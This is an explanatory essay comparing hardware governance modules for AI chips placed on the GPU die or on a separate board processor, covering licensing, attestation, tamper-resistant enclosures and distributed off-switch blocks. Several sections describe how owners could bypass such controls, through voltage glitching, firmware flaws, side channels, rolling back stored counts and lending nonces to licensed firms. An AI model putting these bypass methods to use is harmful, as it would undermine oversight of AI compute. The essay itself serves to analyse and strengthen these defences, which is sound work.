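# Hardware governance modules for AI chips: on the GPU die or on a separate board processor

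## What a governance module does and where it can be placed

A hardware governance module is a circuit or small processor that measures the work an AI chip does, checks it against agreed rules, reports on it, and may block work that breaks the rules. Designers can put the module in two main places. The first is the die of the graphics processing unit (GPU), the piece of silicon that does the computing. An attacker can hardly reach it there, but it takes up area that could hold more computing circuits. The second is a separate security processor on the circuit board, with seals that show tampering and circuits that wipe its secrets when someone opens it.

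Governance modules attract interest because AI development depends on chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied the way data and algorithms can. Only a few companies can design and make the best ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for these chips could leave almost all others unaffected.

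Most proposals are meant for either export control or verifying an international agreement on AI development. The United States began restricting sales of the most capable AI chips to China in October 2022, and smuggling was already under way by the time the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in 2024. A module could make a smuggled chip useless to whoever obtains it. Under an international agreement, each state would want proof that its rivals were complying, without having to show them how its own models work.

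### From the die to the rack

A data-center accelerator (a chip that speeds up AI computation) is built around a main die, which repeats one computing unit many times. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count 192 of these units on an Nvidia Blackwell-generation chip. The die also carries small general-purpose processors for chip management, security and data handling, reportedly 10 to 40 of them on each Nvidia GPU.

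Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the main die in the same package. They hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its working data. A package may also contain chiplets, which are small dies with separate functions. The package sits on a printed circuit board with other chips. In Nvidia's GB200 design, one board has two Blackwell GPUs, a central processor (CPU) that manages them, and two network interface controllers, which handle traffic to the rest of the data center. Each tray holds two boards, so the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack take up 18 trays. Other trays in the rack hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

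Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that monitors the hardware over its own network. In the NVL72, it comes on a plug-in module that an operator can replace without replacing the main board. The controller already has access to readings such as power use, which is why it is repeatedly suggested as a place for a governance module.

Data rates fall steeply with distance from the die. For Nvidia's older H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between the die and its memory (HBM), 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection for add-on devices, which leads out to the wider network. A module that inspects all memory traffic must handle more than twenty times as much data as one at the PCIe connection. A module at the PCIe connection is easier to build, but much of the chip's activity never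 crosses that connection.

### Measuring, checking, blocking and reporting

Offline licensing illustrates everything the module does. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a scheme in which a regulator issues licenses and an AI chip stops working unless it has a current one. Each license is a signed message that permits a chip to do a limited amount of further work.

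Suppose that one license permits 10²² operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit integer operations a second, so at full speed the allowance lasts

10²² ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.05 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days,

and longer if the chip stands idle part of the time. To enforce this the module has to measure, and here a counter of operations is enough. Other rules call for other data. Petrie and Aarne list the contents of HBM, the instructions sent to the chip, traffic between accelerators, the chip's built-in performance counters, and power draw, which an owner can hardly falsify without altering the hardware.

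Before the 58 days are up, the owner requests a new license and loads it. The regulator has signed the license with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The module contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. It checks that the signature is valid, that the license is for this particular chip, and that nobody has loaded it before. Without that last check, an owner could reuse one license indefinitely. One way to do that check is for the module to generate a new random number with each request, which the regulator copies into the license.

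If the license is valid, the module adds the new allowance and the chip keeps running. If no valid license arrives, the module must block something the chip needs, and its options depend on where it is placed. Circuits on the die can block the die's own operations, while a processor elsewhere has to withhold something the chip needs from outside, such as incoming data or the key that decrypts its firmware.

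The module's remaining job is to report. It signs a statement of what it has measured, this time with its own private key, and the owner can hand the statement to the regulator. A module that only measures and reports supports verification, because outsiders learn whether the owner kept to the rules. If it can also block the chip, it supports enforcement too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes enforcement optional and would let the rules be set by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In this design, the module could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrives, which has much the same effect as an expiring license.

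### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

These jobs all rely on a root of trust, the component whose keys and first code all later security checks depend on. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes the root of trust as a signing key embedded in the hardware, together with the logic that uses it. When the chip powers on, a boot process built around the root of trust checks the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's control processors.

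Licensing needs both secure boot and rollback protection. Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware with a valid signature from its manufacturer, so an owner cannot load firmware with the license check removed. With rollback protection, the chip also keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older releases, so the owner cannot go back to one with a known flaw.

Physical attacks can still defeat secure boot. Fault injection disturbs a chip with voltage, light or other means so that a check gives the wrong result. On a device without countermeasures, it can make a forged signature pass as genuine. Petrie and Aarne mention the common defense of repeating important steps several times and checking whether the results agree.

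Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity, software or past use. Many processors can already produce one through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode in which hardware keys sign a record of the software the machine has loaded. An auditor who also receives detailed logs can check them against the signatures, which makes a false record hard to produce. The owner can still run other software that leaves no such record, and Petrie and Aarne conclude that software relying on a TEE can verify how someone used the hardware but cannot enforce a limit on that use. Licensing can provide some enforcement, because a regulator can withhold the next license until the auditors have evidence about the current period.

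### When the owner is the attacker

A governance module has to work against the chip's owner, whereas most chip security protects the owner from others, such as thieves, hackers, or other customers of the same cloud. The owner keeps the chip in a building they choose, can open the rack at any time, and can buy spare chips to practise attacks on. Rohlf (2024) compares hardware-enabled governance to digital rights management, which limits what buyers can do with films and games they have paid for. CNAS gives the related example of multiplayer games, many of which now use a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating.

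CNAS observes that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, calls current TEEs insecure against physical attacks. The best counterexample is the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhone, which CNAS cites and which Rohlf accepts has largely held up in recent years. Rohlf replies that an attacker gains far more by defeating an export-control regime than by unlocking a phone, and will therefore spend more. He seems right about the motive, but it is unclear how much security the extra money would overcome.

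How much protection a module needs depends on the owner. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, which can include an ordinary company evading a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Google's data centers are close to minimally adversarial, because Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised its chips and so has reason to want them to work.

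A covert adversary will tamper only if it is unlikely to be detected. Petrie and Aarne include domestically regulated AI companies in this group. Such a company would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. If inspectors make random visits, it could tamper only in ways that are hard to find, or with a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. Even so, Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped with the modifications that let cars cheat emissions tests. A state whose treaty compliance is being verified is also a covert adversary, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to tampering. It may also have helped design the module, and could have planted a weakness then.

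An overt adversary does not mind being seen to tamper. An example is a state that renounces a treaty and assigns thousands of technical experts to remove the restrictions on its chips. The same government can be covert one year and overt the next, so a defense that relies on exposing cheating works only while the government cares about exposure.

### The vocabulary of tampering

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip, board, tray or rack that reveals or reacts to intrusion. If the enclosure is tamper-evident, intrusion leaves marks that an inspector can find. This deters a covert adversary if inspections take place, but does very little against an overt one. CNAS considers tamper-evident enclosures potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible.

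When a tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, it may immediately erase keys and other secrets (called zeroization or self-wiping) or permanently disable the chip. Erasing a key stops the chip from working only if the chip needs that key to work. Otherwise, the chip can no longer sign reports but still computes as well as before.

Designers can also avoid storing a key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or structure whose small manufacturing variations yield a secret key when the device measures them. If the structure is part of the enclosure wall, breaking through the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key.

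Several of the proposals describe enclosures as "tamper-proof", but the term is best read as an aim. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures now available, and say that the cost of compromising each additional device is hard to estimate.

### Stealing a secret and bypassing a restriction

Attackers of these systems want either a secret or unrestricted use of their chips, and the number of chips they must break differs enormously between the two. One compromised chip may be enough to get a secret, such as the weights of a valuable model or a key that signs attestations. But defeating the license check on one accelerator frees only that accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne put the number needed to get round a licensing scheme at thousands or even millions. The second kind of attack therefore depends on the cost per chip, the success rate, and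 the supply of equipment and skilled people.

Rohlf compares two attacks on governance modules. In the first, every module contains the same memory-safety bug (a programming error that can let an attacker run their own code), so an attacker who finds it can cheaply compromise them all. In the second, each module has a different PUF-derived key, and the attacker must use custom hardware to extract it and repeat that expense for each module. Rohlf asks that the cost of an attack grow at least linearly with the number of modules.

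A secret shared by many chips, like a shared flaw, can let one breach compromise all of them. Suppose a design makes the chip's firmware unreadable without a key that the enclosure destroys on tampering. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain the readable firmware only once to unlock every device, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. In the licensing example, the most dangerous secret is the regulator's private key, which is kept off the chip. A thief who stole it could license every chip in the world. The module holds only the public key, which can't be used to forge a license.

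### Where the question of placement came from

Rohlf's essay of April 7th, 2024 compares placement on the die and on the board to illustrate how hardware designs differ. He writes that components on the GPU die make physical attacks harder but use "valuable real estate" that could otherwise hold more cores. A purpose-built processor on the board could instead have tamper-detection seals and self-wiping, and perhaps a PUF for stronger cryptographic guarantees. He doesn't quantify these tradeoffs. He adds that circuits on the die might be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use, and that no hardware approach is immune to physical attack by a state that can acquire many of the devices.

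Rohlf was responding to two documents from January 2024, the CNAS report and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The CNAS report's central proposal was a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would keep the chip from running unless it had valid, current firmware and, where applicable, a current operating license. The report describes mechanisms built "directly into chips or associated hardware", so its definition covers both the GPU die and a separate board processor.

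Later proposals were more specific. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* required that there be no feasible way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting an auxiliary secure processor between the accelerator chip and the outside world, with both chips inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Tampering would wipe the secrets on both chips and disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. A proof of concept was being built for under $5,000 per unit, mostly the price of the AI processor, though its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

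The 2025 flexHEG reports, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, call the module a guarantee processor and no longer tie it to one position. Petrie and Aarne consider the main die, a chiplet, the HBM, the network interface controller and the management module. They expect the main die to give the best security and access to data. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to modify, and because the module is made as part of the chip, smugglers cannot divert chips before it is installed. Putting the module on the main die requires the chip manufacturer's cooperation and excludes existing chips. In September 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* went further and proposed thousands of security blocks on each chip, each of which would check for authorization and block essential operations without it.

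### The module and its enclosure are separate choices

Rohlf's example relies on the die being inherently hard to reach and protects the board processor with seals and self-wiping. This pairing is sensible but not required, because a designer can also put a GPU with an on-die module inside a sealed box. Petrie and Aarne treat the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure as components that function separately, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also discusses the size of the enclosure separately from the choice between on-chip and off-chip mechanisms.

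An enclosure can surround a chip, a board, a tray, a rack, or even a whole data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator. But anyone who opens one, whether an attacker or a technician making a legitimate repair, gains access to many GPUs. Repairs are fairly common. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected ones.

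The module's location and its physical protection constrain each other. If the module is on the die, a barrier around the chip alone can protect both the module and its measurements, and an attacker who got through it would probably still need advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam machine, to alter the circuits. A larger enclosure around that barrier would make it harder to get such tools to the chip. A separate processor needs a larger enclosure that covers the processor, the GPU and the connection between them, because someone who can reach that connection may be able to feed the processor false readings or detach it from the GPU.

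## A single security block on the GPU die

The simplest on-die design puts the whole governance module in one block. This block is a small processor with its own memory and cryptographic circuits, in the same silicon as the units that do the AI work. The module can read the chip's activity over internal wires. It needs the server to provide only power and a way to receive licenses.

### One license from start to finish

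Suppose that the module enforces the license for 10²² operations described above. It first has to count. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities it could meter, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, NVLink traffic, energy and clock cycles, and note that modern GPUs already track many of them. Operations are the most direct measure, but the count grows very fast. On an H100 at full speed, an ordinary 64-bit counter would overflow after

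2⁶⁴ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9,300 seconds, or about 2.6 hours.

The circuit would need 74 bits to hold the full allowance, unless it counted in larger units. Petrie's licensing paper argues for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track, harder to tamper with, and a good proxy for the arithmetic done in training. At two billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years. But cycles in which the chip is waiting for data would also count against the owner's allowance.

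The performance counters on today's GPUs are not secure enough for this job, because the user can reset them. A secure meter has to block resets unless a defined event, such as a new license, permits them.

The new license arrives from the server's CPU through memory that the owner controls. The module should copy it into private memory before checking it, so that the owner can't change it during the check. The module can then check the signature, the device number and the random number as described above. The regulator's public key belongs in read-only memory or in fuses, so that nobody can replace it, though it doesn't need to be secret.

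If the allowance runs out, the module has to restrict the chip. It could refuse at startup to launch firmware that the GPU needs. This is a small extension of secure boot, but a chip that stays on for months would not be checked again until it restarted. The module could also tell the GPU's management processor to stop scheduling work. This takes effect at any time, but it relies on all the firmware that runs on that processor. A more direct method is a wire from the module that stops the clock or blocks instructions in the compute units. This involves no other software, but it makes the wire an obvious target, which is one reason to spread the check over many blocks.

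Whichever method the designer chooses, the chip should run only while the module actively permits it. Otherwise an owner could lift the restriction by stopping the module's signal.

To make its report, the module combines its count, the license number and a random number from the regulator, then signs them with a private key that never leaves the block. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating this key on the device. If the factory generates it elsewhere and copies it in, the regulator must trust the factory to delete its copy.

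### What Nvidia already puts on the die

Much of the hardware for these steps exists. Each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, according to a talk by Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans, summarized in RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). These cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and Nvidia has been replacing its older Falcon controllers with them since 2016. They serve more than 30 applications, including video codecs, memory controllers and power management, so most of them have nothing to do with security.

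The older arrangement already had a strict hierarchy. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers Nvidia's Ampere generation and earlier, hardware verifies the signature of the most privileged firmware before it runs. That firmware can reach almost everything on the chip, and it verifies and loads the less privileged code. Fernandes (2025), an Nvidia engineer, submitted the page in a patch titled *docs* and drew all of its information from public sources.

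On the later Hopper and Blackwell generations, the root of trust is a dedicated Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host CPU. It checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP).

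Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's main components. The last column below is an inference from what each component does now, not an Nvidia plan.

| Component | Present job | Possible governance use |
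|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Checks the first firmware at startup | Refuse to start an unlicensed GPU |
| GPU System Processor | Manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver | Read counters and stop scheduling work |
| SEC2, a security processor | Verifies and decrypts incoming data; signs attestation reports | Check licenses and sign usage reports |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving protected memory and decrypt data entering it | Meter or limit data transfers |

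The GSP is the most obvious host for a governance module because, according to RISC-V International, it has full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers.

Signing is the step Nvidia has come closest to completing. During manufacturing, it burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a separate attestation key, so changing the firmware changes the key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of further certificates leads back to Nvidia.

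Gu and colleagues found that each report has 64 records, each holding a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with Nvidia's reference values and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The hashes identify what the GPU has loaded but don't measure how much work it has done, so a usage report would need an additional field and a secure meter to fill it.

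Outsiders still don't know exactly which processor does what. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 handles attestation, but according to an Nvidia talk, the Foundation Security Processor does. The kernel documentation leaves SEC2 out of the startup sequence on both Hopper and Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's driver that Blackwell can also start the GSP through SEC2. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It matters more to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the module.

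Several other companies build security processors into their main chips. *HECTOR-V*, by Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues, cites Apple's Secure Enclave Processor and Microsoft's Pluton. Intel's Management Engine, which Petrie and Aarne mention, already handles licensing of chip capabilities on many Intel CPUs, but its design is closed. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust designed to be built into data-center chips. An open block like this would let outsiders inspect the logic that holds the keys while the rest of the GPU stayed proprietary. It would still need trustworthy connections to the meters and the compute units, because otherwise it could sign a false count.

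### Who the existing hardware protects

Nvidia built most of these features for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider. The customer's virtual machine is trusted, but the host computer running it is not. In governance, the same owner may control both the virtual machine and the host, in which case the trusted software is the attacker's.

In Nvidia's current scheme, a verifier in the customer's virtual machine checks the attestation report, and the user can then choose to switch the GPU into its ready state. A customer who wants protection has good reason to wait for the result, but an owner trying to avoid a restriction would skip the check. For governance, circuits on the die therefore have to decide whether the GPU enters the ready state.

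Blackwell has something closer to such a gate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the GPU releases the session keys for protected communication only after the attestation chain validates. Nvidia has therefore shown that a GPU can withhold something valuable until a check succeeds. But users can leave confidential computing off, and the GPU still computes without it.

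Gu and colleagues also tested how well the H100 isolates its internal controls. They tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in a 16-megabyte window through which a host can reach the GPU's registers, the storage cells that hold settings and status. In normal operation, 7.94% of the positions, or about 333,000, returned a non-zero value. With confidential computing on, only 1,042 did, and Nvidia doesn't publish what those registers do. A governance module would need the same barrier around its counters in every mode, and an auditor would want an explanation of any register that stayed readable.

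The researchers found weaknesses in the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. The GPU encrypts the contents of these messages, but most of the accompanying data stays readable in memory shared with the host. An attacker who controls the host could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the markers that show where the next message begins. A license containing a random number would resist these attacks well, because a repeated copy fails the check and the chip eventually stops if the owner drops the license. A command to slow the GPU would be more vulnerable, because the owner benefits if it never arrives.

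### Getting at the circuits

An on-die module has no exposed connection to the GPU, which gives it a large physical advantage over a chip mounted elsewhere. Google's Titan security chip sits beside the processor it protects and communicates over a slow link on the board. Nasahl and colleagues point out that an attacker can probe such a link, and that moving the security processor onto the main chip makes this harder. On a GPU die, the counter value, the result of the license check and the signal that stops the compute units can all travel through wires inside the chip.

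To reach those wires, an attacker has to open the package without destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues describe the dense connections and protective layers in modern GPU packages, and expect that trying to open one would carry a high risk of permanent damage. They did not test this expectation, but give it as a reason for leaving such attacks out of their study. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing resists sophisticated physical tampering.

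Inside the package, the attacker has to find a few important wires among billions of components. O'Gara and colleagues observe that shrinking features and a growing number of metal layers make it harder to locate and alter a particular security circuit. The same complexity makes it harder for defenders to find a hidden circuit added during design or manufacturing.

O'Gara and colleagues also give the main counterargument. Scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's layout, and focused ion beams, which can cut or add connections on a finished chip, are getting cheaper. Semiconductor companies need ways to inspect and modify their own faulty chips, and each improvement in those methods also helps attackers. O'Gara and colleagues give no prices or resolutions, so the speed of this trend is unclear.

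I would expect small features to protect some parts of the module much better than others.

Wires in a chip's upper metal layers are much wider than those next to the transistors, so a single stop signal that runs through the upper layers would be easier to cut than logic in the lowest ones. To counter this, a designer can route the signal deeper or make the compute units stop when they lose the signal. The risk of ruining a chip deters an attacker who needs a key from one particular GPU more than it deters a state with thousands of spare GPUs, which can practise until its success rate is acceptable.

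### Faults through the power supply

Some attacks don't require access to the buried wires, because the die takes its power from the board, which the owner controls. The clearest published example is an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, a security core inside AMD's server CPUs that acts as their root of trust. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes how researchers disturbed the chip's input voltage and caused an error in the processor's read-only boot code, which gave them full control of the processor. The attack needs no chip-editing equipment, and it worked on Epyc server CPUs from all three generations that then supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3).

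The researchers also extracted the secrets behind the processor's attestation keys. AMD had tied each key to particular firmware versions so that a chip running old firmware could not pass as an updated one. The researchers could use the secrets to derive valid keys for every combination of versions, and then attack other machines using only software, without physical access.

If a governance module were breached in a similar way, the owner could use control of the boot process to load firmware without a license check, but only on the chip under attack. The owner could also use the extracted keys to sign false reports in that chip's name, and a firmware update would not fix this if the fused secret stayed the same. Nvidia also derives its attestation keys from a fused secret and firmware measurements, so its GPUs would have the same problem if an attacker obtained that secret. The regulator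 could revoke the chip's certificate if it learned of the theft.

The AMD result shows that a root of trust can be vulnerable to physical attack even when it is on the main die, though it does not establish that Nvidia's boot code has the same weakness. Designers can repeat important checks and add circuits that detect abnormal voltage and respond to it. On some Nvidia boards, the GPU's own boot code and an external root of trust, Microchip's CEC1736, both check the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. A fault in one check would leave the other in place, although an owner can reach the board chip more easily than the GPU's internal circuits.

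### Firmware flaws and shared resources

Putting a module on the die does not fix errors in its code. Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, or to steal the source code from its developers. Obscuring the code would not guarantee security, and flaws are unusually hard to patch when the attacker owns the device and may prefer to keep the flawed version.

The amount of code therefore matters. Nasahl and colleagues cite a rough rate of 1 to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, firmware with 50,000 lines would contain 50 to 1,250 bugs, and a license checker with 2,000 lines would contain 2 to 50. Only some would be useful to an attacker. The GSP is at a disadvantage because it has many duties. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send it. Its access to the whole GPU makes it useful for governance, but a flaw in how it handles any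 of those commands might give an attacker the same access.

As a precaution, Nvidia's RISC-V software includes a separation kernel, a small program that divides a processor into partitions that engineers can verify independently. RISC-V International reports that an internal team also tries to break Nvidia's designs. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic appears to be formally verified, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, and a specification written for confidential computing may not treat the chip's owner as an attacker.

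A further risk comes from hardware that trusted and untrusted programs share. If both run on the same processor core, one can often learn about the other by timing its own operations. Van der Maas and Moore (2020), in *Protecting Enclaves from Intra-Core Side-Channel Attacks through Physical Isolation*, list five types of leak within a core, including branch prediction and speculative execution leaks, in which a processor guesses what it will need to do next. They judge that Intel's SGX, which runs protected programs on the main CPU cores, blocks none of them. Their design, Praesidio, removes all five by giving protected programs separate secure cores, without changing the fast cores.

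Nasahl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing three arrangements. A protected mode on the main processor is fast and needs no additional processor, but it shares caches and other resources with untrusted programs. An external chip avoids this sharing, but its link to the main processor is slow and exposed. A separate security core on the main die has its own caches and instruction pipeline and a fast internal connection, but it takes up some additional die area. In their HECTOR-V design, each core has an identity number that is wired into its connection to the rest of the chip and that software cannot change. Devices such as memory check this number with every request.

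Nvidia's security processors are already separate from the GPU's main compute units, so an AI workload does not run on the same core as the attestation code. But separate cores can still leak information through resources outside them. Van der Maas and Moore had to restrict access to the shared cache and rely on further measures for main memory. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) puts the barrier outside the cores. Each core or accelerator connects to the rest of the chip through a small hardware unit that controls its communication, and the unit's settings can be locked so that even the operating system's kernel can't change them. This design reduced the hardware a user has to trust by a factor of 1.8 and the software by a factor of 3.42.

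A GPU designer could use the same method to give a governance module fixed connections to the meters and compute units. Some leaks would remain, because the parts of TeeM3 still share memory and the on-chip network. Asmussen and colleagues also exclude software attacks that measure power or flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. Van der Maas and Moore exclude all physical attacks, arguing that these are harder to carry out at scale. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but a governance module has to work in the owner's building, where the owner has physical access to the chip.

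Side channels mainly threaten the module's reports, because signing a report requires a secret key and checking a license does not. An unprotected circuit could reveal that key through its power use or electromagnetic emissions. O'Gara and colleagues warn that machine learning is making measurements of these signals more effective against established defenses.

The location of the module's working memory also matters. When an H100 starts, it loads the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's device memory, which is in the HBM stacks beside the die. The signature check happens at loading, but the processor keeps using the code afterwards. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM and that the later B100 does, although cloud providers did not yet offer B100s with confidential computing for testing. The connection between die and HBM is hard to reach because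 it is inside the package, but a module that keeps its code and counters in HBM still sends some signals off the die. A small block with enough private memory for its own program would avoid this problem.

### Remembering the count without power

A module also has to keep its state when the power is off. If the count returned to zero at every restart, an owner could run forever on one license by switching the chip off and on. Flash memory holds data without power and can be rewritten many times, but leading-edge logic dies generally do not include it because flash cells are difficult to make with the same manufacturing process. These dies do have fuses, which keep their values without power but can change only once.

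Nvidia's GPUs follow this division. The permanent identity key is in fuses on the die. Gu and colleagues found that the confidential computing setting can be stored in an EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the GPU also saves settings for error correction, NVLink and other functions, and applies them at later startups.

An owner can reach a separate memory chip much more easily than a wire inside the die. Encryption and a signature would stop the owner from writing a false count, but not from saving a copy of the memory when the license is new and restoring it when the allowance is almost gone. The old copy is genuine, so its signature is valid. To detect the substitution, the die must store a value that changes and cannot be returned to an earlier state.

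Fuses can do this for rare events. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each increment, for example each time the owner activates a license. An H100 at full speed uses up a 10²²-operation license in 58 days, so it would need about 32 fuses in five years. Burning a fuse for every hour of work instead would take almost 44,000. Fuses are therefore practical for counting licenses but not for tracking how much of a license remains.

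To track the remaining allowance, O'Gara and colleagues consider saving the count to flash about once an hour, because more frequent writes would be slow and could wear out the memory. An attacker could then cut the power just before each save and get almost an hour of unrecorded work. They suggest either a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the final value when power fails, or adding a fixed amount to the count at each startup. One hour of full-speed work is about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, and adding that amount at every startup would use only 0.07% of the license. This second method still depends on memory that the owner cannot roll back.

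The module could avoid rewritable storage by discarding any remaining allowance when it loses power. At startup it would generate a new random number and wait for a license containing that number, so earlier licenses would not work. The operator would need a new license from the regulator's server after every power failure, including failures that affect a whole data center. Smaller licenses would reduce the allowance lost each time but require more frequent renewals.

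Loss of power affects tamper detection more seriously. A die without power can't measure its surroundings, run a clock or erase a key, but its identity key remains in its fuses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that safeguards could lapse whenever the hardware is unpowered, and suggest keeping power connected even during shipping, with batteries or capacitors as backup. These parts can't be on the die, so an on-die module that must detect tampering at all times needs a power source in the package, on the board or in a surrounding enclosure.

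## Many small security blocks spread across the die

A single module has to send a signal to the rest of the chip, and anyone who overrides that signal has an unrestricted GPU. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes avoiding this by putting thousands of security blocks on each accelerator. Each block checks for a license and also performs a small function that the chip needs. An attacker would have to bypass each block separately without damaging the computing circuits around it. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

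This is probably the strongest form of on-die placement described in detail, but it is a paper design, and no prototype is publicly known as of late 2026. Petrie presents it as a more secure successor to the firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, which could run on existing chips but has single points of failure. He aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. His more ambitious goal is to stop a state that openly tries to unlock its chips.

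### One block at work

Each block repeats the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce and returns it.
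4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits, and checks that the license matches its current nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs, and stops at zero.

The operation can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for 0 or right for 1. Because the block itself routes the packets, cutting it out would break one of the chip's data paths.

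Because the allowance starts from zero, the blocks need no memory that survives a power failure, and a chip that a thief unplugs won't work again without a new license. To shut a chip down, the authorizer stops issuing licenses, so it never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip in a shielded building. But a chip that stays powered will run until its allowance is gone, so smaller licenses allow a faster shutdown.

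The processor that carries the messages does not need to be secure, because a block will reject any license that has changed on the way. The messages contain little data, with 1,000 nonces taking up 16 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that even this small exchange may worry operators who keep a data center cut off from outside networks, since the same channel could carry stolen data.

### A chip without secrets

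Each block checks licenses but signs nothing, so the only key it holds is the public one. An attacker who scans the block under a microscope or records its power use finds no secret to steal.

The drawback is that a block without a secret can't prove which chip it belongs to. In the main design, a license is tied only to a random number, or nonce. The holder of a smuggled chip could pass its nonces to a licensed company, which could submit them as its own. If the company left some of its own chips idle, the authorizer would see a normal number of requests. Petrie leaves authorization decisions out of scope and does not discuss this case. This loophole makes the scheme less effective against smuggling, but it would not undermine a general halt in which nobody receives licenses.

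One of his three variants would fix this. Instead of using a random number generator, each block forms its nonce from a permanent ID and a count of the licenses it has used. A license for a smuggled chip would then have to carry that chip's ID. Petrie himself proposes the variant because random number generators are hard to verify. Antifuses, memory cells that a high voltage permanently switches from open to connected, store the count. Daily licenses for five years need about 2,000 of them. Several blocks would probably share one high-voltage source. If an attacker disabled it, their counts would stop advancing and used licenses could work again.

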